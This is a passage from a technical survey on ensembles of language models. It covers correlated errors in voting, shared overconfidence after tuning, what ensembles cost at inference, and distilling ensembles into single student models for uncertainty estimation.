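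Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to beat the strongest model to correlated errors, since the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may overstate the correlation. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, any question that only one model missed counts as 100%. The models' unequal quality also matters, because weaker models could outvote the strongest. The vote was almost ten points more accurate than the models' average of 74.5%, and only the strongest model beat it.

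Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern among their open models. None of the 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five models was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Among five-model mixtures, a mixture's error correlated at 0.98 with its members' average error and only −0.10 with how correlated the members' errors were. Diversity did help when the models were of similar quality. A mixture of the five models closest in accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of those models' single-model teams, though it was not better than the best of those teams.

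Majority voting can also favour a common misconception. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA questions that offer both a plausible false answer and a noncommittal one such as "I don't know". The majority vote chose the false answer on 36.4% of these questions, the best single model on 33.7%, and a neural network that combined the models' answers on 26.1%. The network was also better calibrated. Among answers given a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, about 65% of the best single model's were correct, compared with 78% of the network's.

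Polling more often does not solve the problem. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling with 25 times the computation of a single answer gave no consistent gain in accuracy across five benchmarks. Varying the instructions did not help in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) either. Its system for competition mathematics gave each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards, to make the errors less correlated. The accuracy of individual attempts mattered far more than the variety of strategies.

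### When models scatter instead

Other studies, including the experiments by Hamidieh and colleagues in the previous section, find that models diverge when they are wrong. The findings conflict partly because the baselines differ. Hamidieh and colleagues compared several models with repeated answers from one model, whereas Kim and colleagues compared them with random choice. The Fermi study supports both views, because the correlation between different models was 0.591, which is far from zero but well below the 0.906 between samples from one model.

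The form of the question explains more. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, separates missing the same question from giving the same wrong answer to it. Let *p* be a model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, which varies with the question's difficulty, and let *s* be the chance that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. The probability that all *M* models agree on that answer is then

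$$s^M\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-p)^M\bigr].$$

Under Liu's assumptions about difficulty, four models that are each right 46% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.5 would all be wrong on the same 31% of questions, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. They would all give the same wrong answer on 13% of questions if *s* is 0.8, but on only 0.25% if *s* is 0.3. Pooling can't reveal mistakes on which all the models agree, so it would miss about fifty times as many in the first case, even though the error correlation is the same.

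Multiple choice raises *s* by showing every model the same tempting wrong answer, whereas a calculation can go wrong in many ways. When the wrong answers differ, voting can succeed even if most answers are wrong, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out. If 40% of the answers are right and the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong values, the right answer gets four times as many votes as any other.

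Liu tested one panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The last column of the table gives the share of the panel's wrong answers that were unanimous.

| Questions | Form of answer | Panel's accuracy | All four give the same wrong answer | Share of the panel's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Open | 97.3% | 1.4% | 52% |
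| MATH-500 | Open | 95.6% | 0.4% | 9% |
| OlympiadBench | Open | 73.4% | 4.0% | 15% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Open | 56.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Four options | 36.9% | 3.0% | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Mostly ten options | 45.8% | 14.3% | 26% |

The explanation fits MMLU-Pro and the AIME competition problems, but it fits the other rows less well. The panel agreed on wrong answers more often on OlympiadBench than on GPQA, although the Olympiad problems have open answers. Half of the few mistakes on school maths were unanimous, possibly because some of the reference answers are wrong. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro result to its ten options, but more options should make chance agreement rarer.

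The GPQA figure may also be too low to generalise. The panel answered 37% of these questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 63% right in a separate test on 48 of them. Models that are close to guessing spread their answers across the options even when they share misconceptions.

Models also differ in which errors they repeat. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) sorted four models' errors on factual questions by whether resampling can reveal them. The share that was hard to reveal ranged from 16% to 77% across models, and the same prompt often produced such an error in one model but not in another. At least two of the four generate text by diffusion, refining the whole answer instead of writing it word by word, so these models probably differ more than most commercial ones.

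### Shared answers and shared confidence

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether models are confident in the same mistakes. In the main experiment, 53 students each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question. Confidence is the share of those answers that match the most common one. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's average confidence was 0.89, but its most common answer was right only 48% of the time.

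GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong, meaning it was wrong with at least 80% of its answers agreeing, under every student's prompt on 28% of the questions and under at least one student's prompt on 50%. So on more than half of the questions where any prompt led to a confident mistake, all of them did. Only about 2.5 students tested each question on average, and they may have shared code, so a larger and more varied set of prompts would probably share fewer of these mistakes.

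Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions.

| Claude model | Questions it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters, and every result except Opus's is statistically significant. On the mistakes they shared, GPT-4.1's confidence averaged about 0.85 and the Claude models' about 0.78. A linear pool of GPT-4.1 and Sonnet would therefore still have a confidence of roughly 0.8 in a wrong answer on 10 of the 46 questions (22%). The samples are small, and some answer keys may be wrong, which would make correct models look as if they shared an error.

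Some of this confidence depends on the layout of the question. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in content on only 56% of 48 questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models also chose the letter D too rarely, whichever option it labeled. Members that all see the options in the same order can share this kind of bias, and averaging over several orders reduces it.

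Models whose errors are less correlated do not always form a better-calibrated ensemble. Liu found that agreement between different models led to more accurate answers than agreement between samples from one model. When the members were equally accurate, however, the share of agreeing samples from one model was a better-calibrated confidence score. This may be because pooling can make predictions underconfident, as described earlier, which a temperature fitted after pooling can correct.

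### Adding a member with different tuning

If tuning causes the shared overconfidence, a base model would be a useful ensemble member. Base models are usually well calibrated and, as the Llama 2 comparison showed, can rank their answers better than tuned models do. Suppose a tuned model is right 70% of the time and always 95% confident. A base model gives half of the tuned model's answers a probability of 0.80 and the other half 0.60, and both probabilities are calibrated.

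| Confidence in the tuned model's answer | First half | Second half | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.273 |
| Tuned model with a temperature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Average of tuned and base model | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.218 |
| Base model's probability | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.200 |

Averaging the tuned model with the base model removes half of the overconfidence, because only the tuned model is overconfident. In this case it is better to keep the tuned model's answer and use the base model's probability for it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a similar procedure in which a second model reads the first model's answer once to measure how improbable its words are. In one example, the second model gave a low probability to "1942", which the first model had stated confidently and wrongly.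 The second model need not be a base model, but a tuned one may share the mistake.

No published study appears to measure how much adding a base model to a pool of tuned models improves the pool's calibration. Developers of the strongest closed models generally do not offer the base versions, so the base member would often be weaker than the others. It would also need few-shot examples to answer in the right format.

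Developers could also train members with different rewards. A model trained with a scheme that tolerates underconfidence could offset one trained only for correctness, but their calibration errors would cancel exactly only by luck. Tan and colleagues made a model well calibrated by changing its reward, so a developer who controls the training would do better to reward every member with a proper scoring rule.

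To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers could take open base models from several developers and tune each in four ways: supervised training alone, DPO on one shared set of preferences, reinforcement learning for correctness, and reinforcement learning with the Brier scheme. If tuning makes models share their overconfidence, two different base models given the same preference tuning should give the same wrong answers with high confidence more often than their untuned versions do. Pairs tuned in different ways should do so at a rate between those two.

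The pairs of models being compared should have similar accuracy, because accurate models agree more regardless of how they were tuned. Every model should answer the same plain prompt, with the options shown in several orders and no chat template, since a template affects calibration by itself. Researchers should also repeat the measurement after fitting a temperature to each model. If the excess of shared confident mistakes then disappears, tuning only made the models more confident in answers they already shared, and fitting temperatures on a few hundred labelled questions can correct the ensemble's overconfidence. If the excess remains, tuning has moved the models towards the same wrong answers, and neither temperature scaling nor adding members with the same tuning will identify those answers.

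## What an ensemble costs at inference

Models from different developers share fewer confident mistakes than prompts or adapters do, but they also take the most resources to run. Every ensemble needs more computation per question than a single model, and some also need more memory or take longer to answer.

### Passes, memory and delay

A language model generates an answer in two phases. In the prefill phase, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and caches intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token. In the decoding phase, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a new pass through the network for each token. If each of the *M* members generates its own answer, the ensemble needs *M* prefills and *M* decodings, whether the members are prompts, adapters or whole models.

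The three kinds differ mainly in memory. According to Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-13b takes up 25 GB on disk and about 6 seconds to load onto a GPU, while one of their adapters takes up 30 MB and 0.1 seconds. For five members, this gives:

| Members | Weights to store | Time to load them in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Five prompts for one model | 25 GB | 6 s |
| Five adapters on one model | 25.15 GB | 6.5 s |
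| Five whole models of this size | 125 GB | 30 s |

Adapters can be larger than this. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of rank-64 adapters for six open models. The adapter for Llama 3 8B is 0.21 GB, about 1% of the model's 16 GB. The adapter for Qwen3 30B A3B is 6.18 GB, about 10% of the model's 60 GB, because the model divides its layers among 128 experts and each has its own low-rank matrices. Five such adapters take about half as much memory as the model.

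Delay depends on how much of the work can run at the same time. Members don't need each other's output, so three models that take 2, 3 and 7 seconds finish in 7 seconds if run in parallel, or 12 if run one after another. But a model must write the paraphrases before it can answer them, and the user can group the answers by meaning only once they are complete.

Even on one GPU, running *M* members rarely takes *M* times as long as running one. Chen and colleagues explain that a single request can keep a GPU busy during prefill, but decoding needs a batch of tens to hundreds of requests to use it fully. On a lightly loaded server, extra members therefore lengthen prefill much more than decoding.

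### Reusing a shared prompt prefix

The cached results for a token depend on all the tokens before it. If two prompts begin with the same document, the server can process the document once and use the results for both. Rewording the start of one prompt changes all its later results, even where the text is identical, so the server can't reuse them.

OpenAI's guide to prompt caching says that the entire prefix must match and, for GPT-5.6 and later models, must be at least 1,024 tokens long. Storing a prefix for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.1 times that price on most of these models. If *M* prompts share *S* tokens and each adds *Q* tokens of its own, the input costs as much as

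$$S\,[1.25 + 0.1(M-1)] + MQ$$

ordinary tokens. Five wordings of a 100-token question after a 4,000-token document cost 7,100 tokens, compared with 20,500 without caching. If the question comes before the document, the cost is 20,500 again. Documents and fixed instructions therefore belong at the start of the prompt and the paraphrase at the end. Shuffling few-shot examples has the same drawback as rewording the start, because nothing after the first moved example can match.

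In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured the savings from prompt caching for research agents with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions. With the best caching strategy for each of four models, cost fell by 41% to 80% and time to first token by 6% to 31%. For the uncached baseline, they put a unique string at the start of the instructions, which prevents caching just as a reworded opening would.

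Caching also limits how much can run in parallel, since one request has to store the prefix before the others can read it. It does little for short questions. With five requests, lengthening a shared prefix to 1,024 tokens so it can be cached is cheaper than leaving it uncached only if the prefix already has at least 338 tokens.

Ensemble members with different weights can't share cached results. Each adapter changes the keys or values the model computes, so an ensemble of five adapters has to process the same document five times.

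### Many adapters in one batch

Adapters can still share most of the arithmetic. For member *m* with input *x<sub>m</sub>*, a layer computes

$$y_m = W^* x_m + c\,B_m A_m x_m.$$

The server multiplies all members' inputs by the frozen matrix *W*\* in one operation, then adds each member's small correction. *EdgeLoRA* (2025) describes a further saving from grouping the inputs that use the same adapter and computing their corrections together.

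An ensemble loses one advantage of a single adapter. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that serving one adapted model adds no delay, because the server can add the correction to *W*\* in advance. Doing this for several members at once would require a full copy of the weights for each.

In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much decoding slows when a batch uses more adapters. In a batch of 256 requests, going from 8 to 128 different adapters raised the median time per token from 22 to 49 milliseconds for Llama-3.2-3B and from 36 to 80 milliseconds for Mistral-7B. A single ensemble of five or eight adapters stays at the fast end of this range. Their system drops a request's adapter partway through the answer and continues with the frozen model. It processed up to three times as many requests per second, with a mean relative accuracy loss of 2.9%.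 Using it with an ensemble would probably make the members' answers less varied, because all members would finish with the same weights.

All the adapters also need to be in GPU memory. When Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters for Mixtral 8x7B with room in memory for only a small share of them, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for their first token. An ensemble needs every member's answer, so one adapter that isn't loaded delays the whole prediction.

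Mühlematter and colleagues compared an ensemble of 16 adapters with one of 16 full copies of an image classifier. The adapter ensemble had about 14 times fewer parameters in total, used 9 times less memory, and was more than 5 times faster when processing one image at a time. Running the copies on separate GPUs would reduce the time per image but require proportionally more GPUs.

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared methods that average over several versions of an adapter. Their own method, which differs from the Bayes-LoRA described earlier, learns a distribution over adapters during training and samples from it to answer. The table gives each method's resource use as a multiple of what one ordinary adapter uses.

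| Method | Versions averaged | Training time | Peak training memory | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Checkpoints from one training run | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Separately trained members | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bayes-LoRA | – | 1.12 | 1.00 | 4.36 |
| BLoB (another learned distribution) | 4 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 2 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 2.79 |

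Training three separate members at once takes three times the memory of training one, but training them in turn takes no more memory than training one. The learned distributions save training time, but most of them take longer to answer than three ordinary members. Bayesian-LoRA can also merge the average adapter into the model and answer at normal speed, but this gives up the averaging over samples.

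### Scoring one answer, and asking only when needed

If the members only have to score an answer, one model can generate it. Every member then processes the whole answer in a single pass, as it would a prompt, and outputs the probability of each token. For a 300-token answer and five members, this takes 300 decoding steps and at most five scoring passes, instead of 1,500 decoding steps.

This method needs access to token probabilities for a given text, which many companies' interfaces don't provide. It also never finds a better answer, and a member that would phrase the same answer differently gives it a low probability. Asking each member whether the answer is right avoids the phrasing problem but uses a few output tokens per member.

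Another way to reduce compute is to run the full ensemble on only some questions. If one member answers every question and the other *M* − 1 answer only a share *f* of them, the average number of calls per question is 1 + *f*(*M* − 1). With five members and *f* = 0.3, this is 2.2 calls instead of 5.

Lin and colleagues suggest using low confidence to trigger a more expensive call, but they did not test this. The rule is risky for a tuned model because confident mistakes, like those GPT-4.1 made under every student's prompt in Ding's experiment, would not trigger the call. It is safer to choose which questions get the call by subject or by how serious a mistake would be, or to use labelled questions to find where the first model is overconfident.

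### What each further member adds

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the approximation that an ensemble of *M* similar members achieves a fraction 1 − 1/*M* of the reduction in log loss that an unlimited number would bring.

| Members | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 80% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.3% |

Their measurements closely match this pattern. For byte-level models with 170 million parameters, adding a second model lowered the loss by 0.0115 nats per byte, and adding a third lowered it by another 0.0038, about 33% as much. Going from five members to ten doubles the compute for a tenth of the possible gain, and the possible gain may be small if the members share most of their errors.

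The natural baseline for an ensemble is repeated sampling from one prompt with the same amount of compute. In the experiments described earlier, spreading a fixed number of answers over several wordings or several models detected mistakes better than drawing them all from one. But these comparisons matched the number of answers, not the compute. Twelve answers to one wording can share a single prefill, while spreading them over six wordings takes six prefills and a model to write the paraphrases.

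### An ensemble against one larger model

The same computation could be used for one larger model instead. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two options for base models by their loss on next-token prediction. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

In their byte-level models, the gap in loss between an ensemble and a single model of similar total size was smaller for larger models. Three models of 6.5 million parameters had a pooled loss of 0.918 nats per byte, compared with 0.859 for one model of 21.4 million trained on the same data. Three models of 50.7 million parameters reached 0.795, compared with 0.764 for one of 170.3 million, so the gap fell from 0.058 to 0.031. In both cases the single model was 11% to 12% larger than the three together, which favours it slightly.

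How the larger model is trained also matters. Two models of 371 million parameters from the DataDecide family had a pooled loss of 0.5594. A model of 759 million parameters trained on the same amount of data had a higher loss, 0.5650. A model of 598 million parameters matched the pair's loss when trained on about a quarter more data, with nearly the same total training compute as the pair. It has 20% fewer parameters than the pair, so it should take less compute to run.

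As models grow, the gain from pooling shrinks more slowly than the gain from using a larger model, so ensembles should eventually do better, but the size at which this would happen is very uncertain. With equal training compute, a DataDecide pair would overtake a single model somewhere between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member. For the Pythia family, with the training data held fixed, the estimate runs from 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion. On specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas, where the members disagree more, many ensembles already did better than a single model. None of these models had preference tuning, so the comparison does not show which option would reduce a tuned model's overconfidence more.

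### A budget for 1,000 questions

Suppose a user has 1,000 questions, each 100 tokens long and about a different 4,000-token document, and each answer takes 300 tokens. OpenAI's price list puts GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. For that model, storing a prefix costs $2.50 per million tokens and reading it costs $0.20. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 for input and $50 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40.

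| Plan | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| One answer from GPT-6 Sol | 11.20 |
| Five answers to one wording, with caching | 28.53 |
| Five wordings, document first, with caching | 33.50 |
| Five wordings, question first | 60.30 |
| One wording for all questions, four more for 30% of them | 19.29 |
| One answer from GPT-6 Astra | 56.00 |
| One answer each from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.80 |

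The cost of the plans with several wordings includes 4.30 dollars for GPT-6 Sol to write the four paraphrases, if every question needs them. When the document comes first in the prompt, five members cost three times as much as one. The user can send the original wording first, to store the document, while GPT-6 Sol writes the paraphrases in another request. The four remaining requests then run in parallel, so the user waits for about two rounds of calls instead of one. If the questions can wait, OpenAI's batch service halves the price of GPT-6 Astra.

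Caching helps less when the answers are long. If the model reasons for 3,000 tokens per answer, answering every question once costs $38.20. Using five wordings costs $168.50 with the document first and $195.30 with the question first, so caching saves 14% instead of 44%.

*LoRazor* reports serving speeds that give a rough estimate of the time adapters would take on a user's own GPU. Five adapters on Mistral-7B would write 1.5 million tokens for the 1,000 questions. At 36 milliseconds per step for a full batch of 256, this takes about three and a half minutes, compared with 42 seconds for one adapter, excluding the time to read the documents. Distilling the ensemble into one model would bring it back to one pass per token.

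## Distilling an ensemble into a single model

In distillation, a developer runs the ensemble once on a large set of questions, stores its predictions, and trains a single student model to reproduce them. The student then answers new questions in a single pass. The training questions need no labels, because the ensemble's predictions are the targets.

### Training on the pooled probabilities

The simplest student learns the linear pool. If *p̄*(*y*) is the pool's probability for answer *y* and *q*(*y*) is the student's, the loss on one question is

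$$-\sum_y \bar p(y)\ln q(y),$$

which is smallest when the two distributions are equal. Because *p̄* is an average over members, this loss is also the average of the losses against each member. The developer can therefore train against one randomly chosen member at each step, and the student still moves towards the pool.

Some distillation methods for language models swap the roles of the two distributions and weight the log ratio by the student's probabilities. Averaged over the members, that loss is

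$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p_m(y)} = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p_{\text{geometric}}(y)} - \ln Z,$$

where *Z* is the constant that normalises the geometric pool. This loss is smallest when the student equals the geometric pool. For the earlier pair of members at 0.99 and 0.60, the usual loss therefore teaches the student 0.795 and the swapped loss 0.924.

Either way, the student learns one probability per answer and loses the members' disagreement. Here are two ensembles with the same average:

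| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Student learns | Entropy of the pool | Members' average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 and 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 and 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The student gives the same output in both cases, so a user can no longer separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

### Students that predict a distribution

A student can keep this information if it predicts how the members' probabilities are spread. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, introduced a student that outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. It has one positive parameter α<sub>c</sub> for each option *c*, and their sum is α<sub>0</sub>. The average probability of option *c* is α<sub>c</sub>/α<sub>0</sub>, and a larger α<sub>0</sub> means that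 the probability vectors lie closer to that average. The loss is the negative log likelihood of the members' predictions:

$$-\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)+\sum_c\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_c(\alpha_c-1)\ln p_m(c),$$

where Γ is the gamma function. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average probabilities. The aleatoric part is the expected entropy of a vector drawn from the Dirichlet distribution,

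$$-\sum_c\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\bigl[\psi(\alpha_c+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\bigr],$$

where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. The epistemic part is the difference between the two.

A Dirichlet distribution with parameters 367 and 157 matches the mean and variance of the first ensemble in the table and has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.001 nats. For the second ensemble, the matching parameters are 1.65 and 0.71, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.16 nats, close to the members' actual disagreement.

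Malinin and colleagues distilled ensembles of 100 image classifiers, using the classifiers' training images. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 and the harder TinyImageNet.

| Model | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, ECE | CIFAR-100, log loss | TinyImageNet, accuracy | TinyImageNet, ECE | TinyImageNet, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 69.6% | 0.093 | 1.16 | 58.2% | 0.183 | 2.15 |
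| Ensemble | 73.7% | 0.012 | 0.88 | 63.4% | 0.038 | 1.51 |
| Student of the average | 72.0% | 0.082 | 1.06 | 61.7% | 0.148 | 1.77 |
| Dirichlet student | 72.1% | 0.049 | 1.14 | 62.4% | 0.072 | 1.83 |

The student trained on the ensemble's average prediction kept more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy but only 14% to 24% of its reduction in ECE. This is probably because members disagree less on images they trained on, so the targets understate the ensemble's uncertainty about new images. The Dirichlet student had a lower ECE but a higher log loss, perhaps because the members' predictions do not follow a Dirichlet distribution. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the predictions may cluster in several places, which one Dirichlet distribution cannot represent.

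The loss also becomes harder to use as the number of options grows, because it contains the logarithm of every probability. Options that no member would choose contribute large terms, and most of a language model's vocabulary is made up of such options. One remedy, described in *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking* (2021), is to derive a Dirichlet distribution from the members' predictions and train the student to match it. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) develops this approach. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes another kind of student, which predicts a mixture with one component for each member.

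### Distilling prompts and adapters

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) tested both kinds of student on text classification with Mistral 7B Instruct. The two teachers were Bayes-LoRA and the weighted prompt ensemble of Tonolini and colleagues. Each student was also Mistral 7B Instruct, with a LoRA adapter and a new output layer. The table shows the results with the prompt ensemble as teacher.

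| Task | ECE, ensemble | ECE, student of the average | ECE, Dirichlet student | Log loss, ensemble | Log loss, student of the average | Log loss, Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.132 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.165 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| YouTube comments | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.097 | 0.295 | 0.279 | 0.294 |
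| Yahoo question topics | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.042 | 2.173 | 1.780 | 1.385 |

The Dirichlet student was 11 to 36 times faster than the ensemble. Both students had a lower log loss than their teacher on every task, whereas a perfect copy would only have matched it. Nemani and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the smoothing effect of the Dirichlet output and partly to their stopping rule, which ended training when the student's log loss on the labelled examples stopped improving. The labels therefore influenced the result even though the training loss did not use them. The main comparisons leave out a recalibrated single model, so they cannot show how much of the low ECE came from the ensemble.

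The Dirichlet student's epistemic score also has a ceiling. Nemani and colleagues keep every α<sub>c</sub> above 1, so on a yes-or-no question the most spread-out distribution available is the uniform one, which has 0.19 nats of epistemic uncertainty. Two ensemble members that give "yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have 0.49 nats, which is above that ceiling.

The quality of the teacher affects a distilled model's calibration more than the form of the student does. Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2026), in *Dist2ill*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six question-answering datasets. The ECE averaged over these datasets was 0.121 for one ordinary adapter and 0.102 for an ensemble of adapters. It was 0.046 for BLoB, which learns a distribution over adapters, and 0.043 for a student trained on BLoB's averaged predictions. The student matched its teacher with a tenth of the passes, but a student that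 perfectly reproduced the ordinary ensemble's predictions would have had an ECE of about 0.10.

### Several reasoning paths in one answer

Distillation is harder for models that reason before answering, since their possible answers do not form a fixed list. For this case, Zhao and colleagues train a model on its own repeated answers:

1. The model answers each training question many times, and the developer calculates the share of each final answer.
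2. The most frequent answers keep their shares, and an entry called "others" receives the rest.
3. The developer joins one reasoning path for each of these answers into a single long response, with a marker after each.
4. The model learns to write such responses. A small added network reads the model's internal state at the markers and learns to predict the shares.

At test time, a single response contains several candidate answers, each with a confidence. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems.

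| Method | MATH-500, right answer found | MATH-500, ECE | MATH-500, tokens | AIME, right answer found | AIME, ECE | AIME, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 84.6% | 0.154 | 825 | 23.3% | 0.768 | 2,582 |
| One Dist2ill response | 82.8% | 0.081 | 1,058 | 20.0% | 0.281 | 1,693 |
| Three separate answers | 85.4% | 0.095 | 2,669 | 26.7% | 0.341 | 8,049 |
| 100 separate answers | 90.0% | 0.043 | – | 48.3% | 0.119 | – |

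The ordinary answer has an implied confidence of 100%, so its ECE equals its error rate. The distilled response had a lower ECE than three separate answers and used far fewer tokens, but its top three candidates included the right answer less often. Its ECE was still about twice that of 100 answers.

The method depends on answer shares being good confidence scores. Zhao and colleagues tested this with eight models on 10,000 problems, and with enough samples most of the models had an ECE below 0.10. Their problems had open answers, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In Ding's experiment with multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's answer shares were far higher than its accuracy, and a student trained on such shares would learn the same overconfidence.

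### Small draft models as stand-ins for members

Some servers already speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large target model checks them all in one pass. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use several such draft models in place of an ensemble of large models.

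The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble is the average KL divergence of its members from their pool *p<sub>T</sub>*. Park and colleagues replace the members with *K* drafts *q<sub>k</sub>*, whose average is *q*<sub>mix</sub>. The result splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p_T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{KL}(q_k\,\|\,q_{\text{mix}}) + \text{KL}(q_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,p_T).$$

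The first part is how much the drafts disagree with each other, and the second is how far their average is from the target. Suppose two drafts give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 and the target gives 0.9. The disagreement is 0.02 nats and the distance from the target is 0.15 nats, so most of the score comes from the drafts giving "yes" a lower probability than the target does. That would be true even if every large model in a real ensemble gave 0.9.

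Park and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the target and trained six 3-billion-parameter draft models on different parts of its answers to school maths problems. Their reference for epistemic uncertainty was the disagreement among three copies of the target with random noise added to their weights. Training the drafts on separate data lowered the typical error against this reference from 0.327 to 0.204, but raised the rank correlation only from 0.88 to 0.92.

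However, training the drafts did not improve their detection of wrong answers. Trained drafts had an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.785 for untrained drafts and 0.782 for a method that runs three noisy copies of the target. Training lowered the ECE from 0.076 to 0.058 after Park and colleagues fitted a classifier on labelled examples to turn the scores into probabilities. Six drafts with 1 billion parameters needed 42% less computation than the three noisy copies and had an AUROC of 0.778. The larger drafts needed slightly more computation than the copies, based on the paper's count of parameters.

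All three noisy copies come from one tuned model, so even a close match to the reference would not reveal the overconfidence that preference tuning added.

### Probes that predict a sampled score

Anyone with access to a model's weights can distil an uncertainty score without retraining the model. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this for semantic entropy, the entropy of ten sampled answers grouped by meaning. Kossen and colleagues labelled each question as having high or low entropy, then trained linear probes (logistic regressions) to predict the label from the hidden state (the vector of numbers inside the network at one token) of a single answer.

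The probes predicted the label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and task. They did nearly as well when given the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The high values on one biomedical dataset were partly an artefact, because it contained many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy.

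In another test, Llama 2 7B received a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training had not included questions with passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with probes trained on correctness labels. Both kinds detected wrong answers about equally well on tasks they had trained on. On new tasks, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11. The entropy probes still did worse than sampling ten answers, and *SEReDeEP* (2025), citing earlier work, reports a precision loss of about 10%. Users without access to the model's weights can instead sample fewer answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimator that needed 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

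Kossen and colleagues sampled from one model with one prompt. The same method could be used to predict an ensemble's disagreement from the hidden state of one member.

### Unfamiliar questions

A student learns to match the ensemble only on the inputs it is trained on. Malinin and colleagues showed this with points arranged in three spiral arms on a plane. Far from the spirals, the 100 networks in their ensemble disagreed, but the Dirichlet student gave low epistemic uncertainty in several regions. Adding a ring of distant points to the training set, with the ensemble's predictions as targets, largely fixed this. Language model developers could likewise train the student on unlabelled questions from many other subjects.

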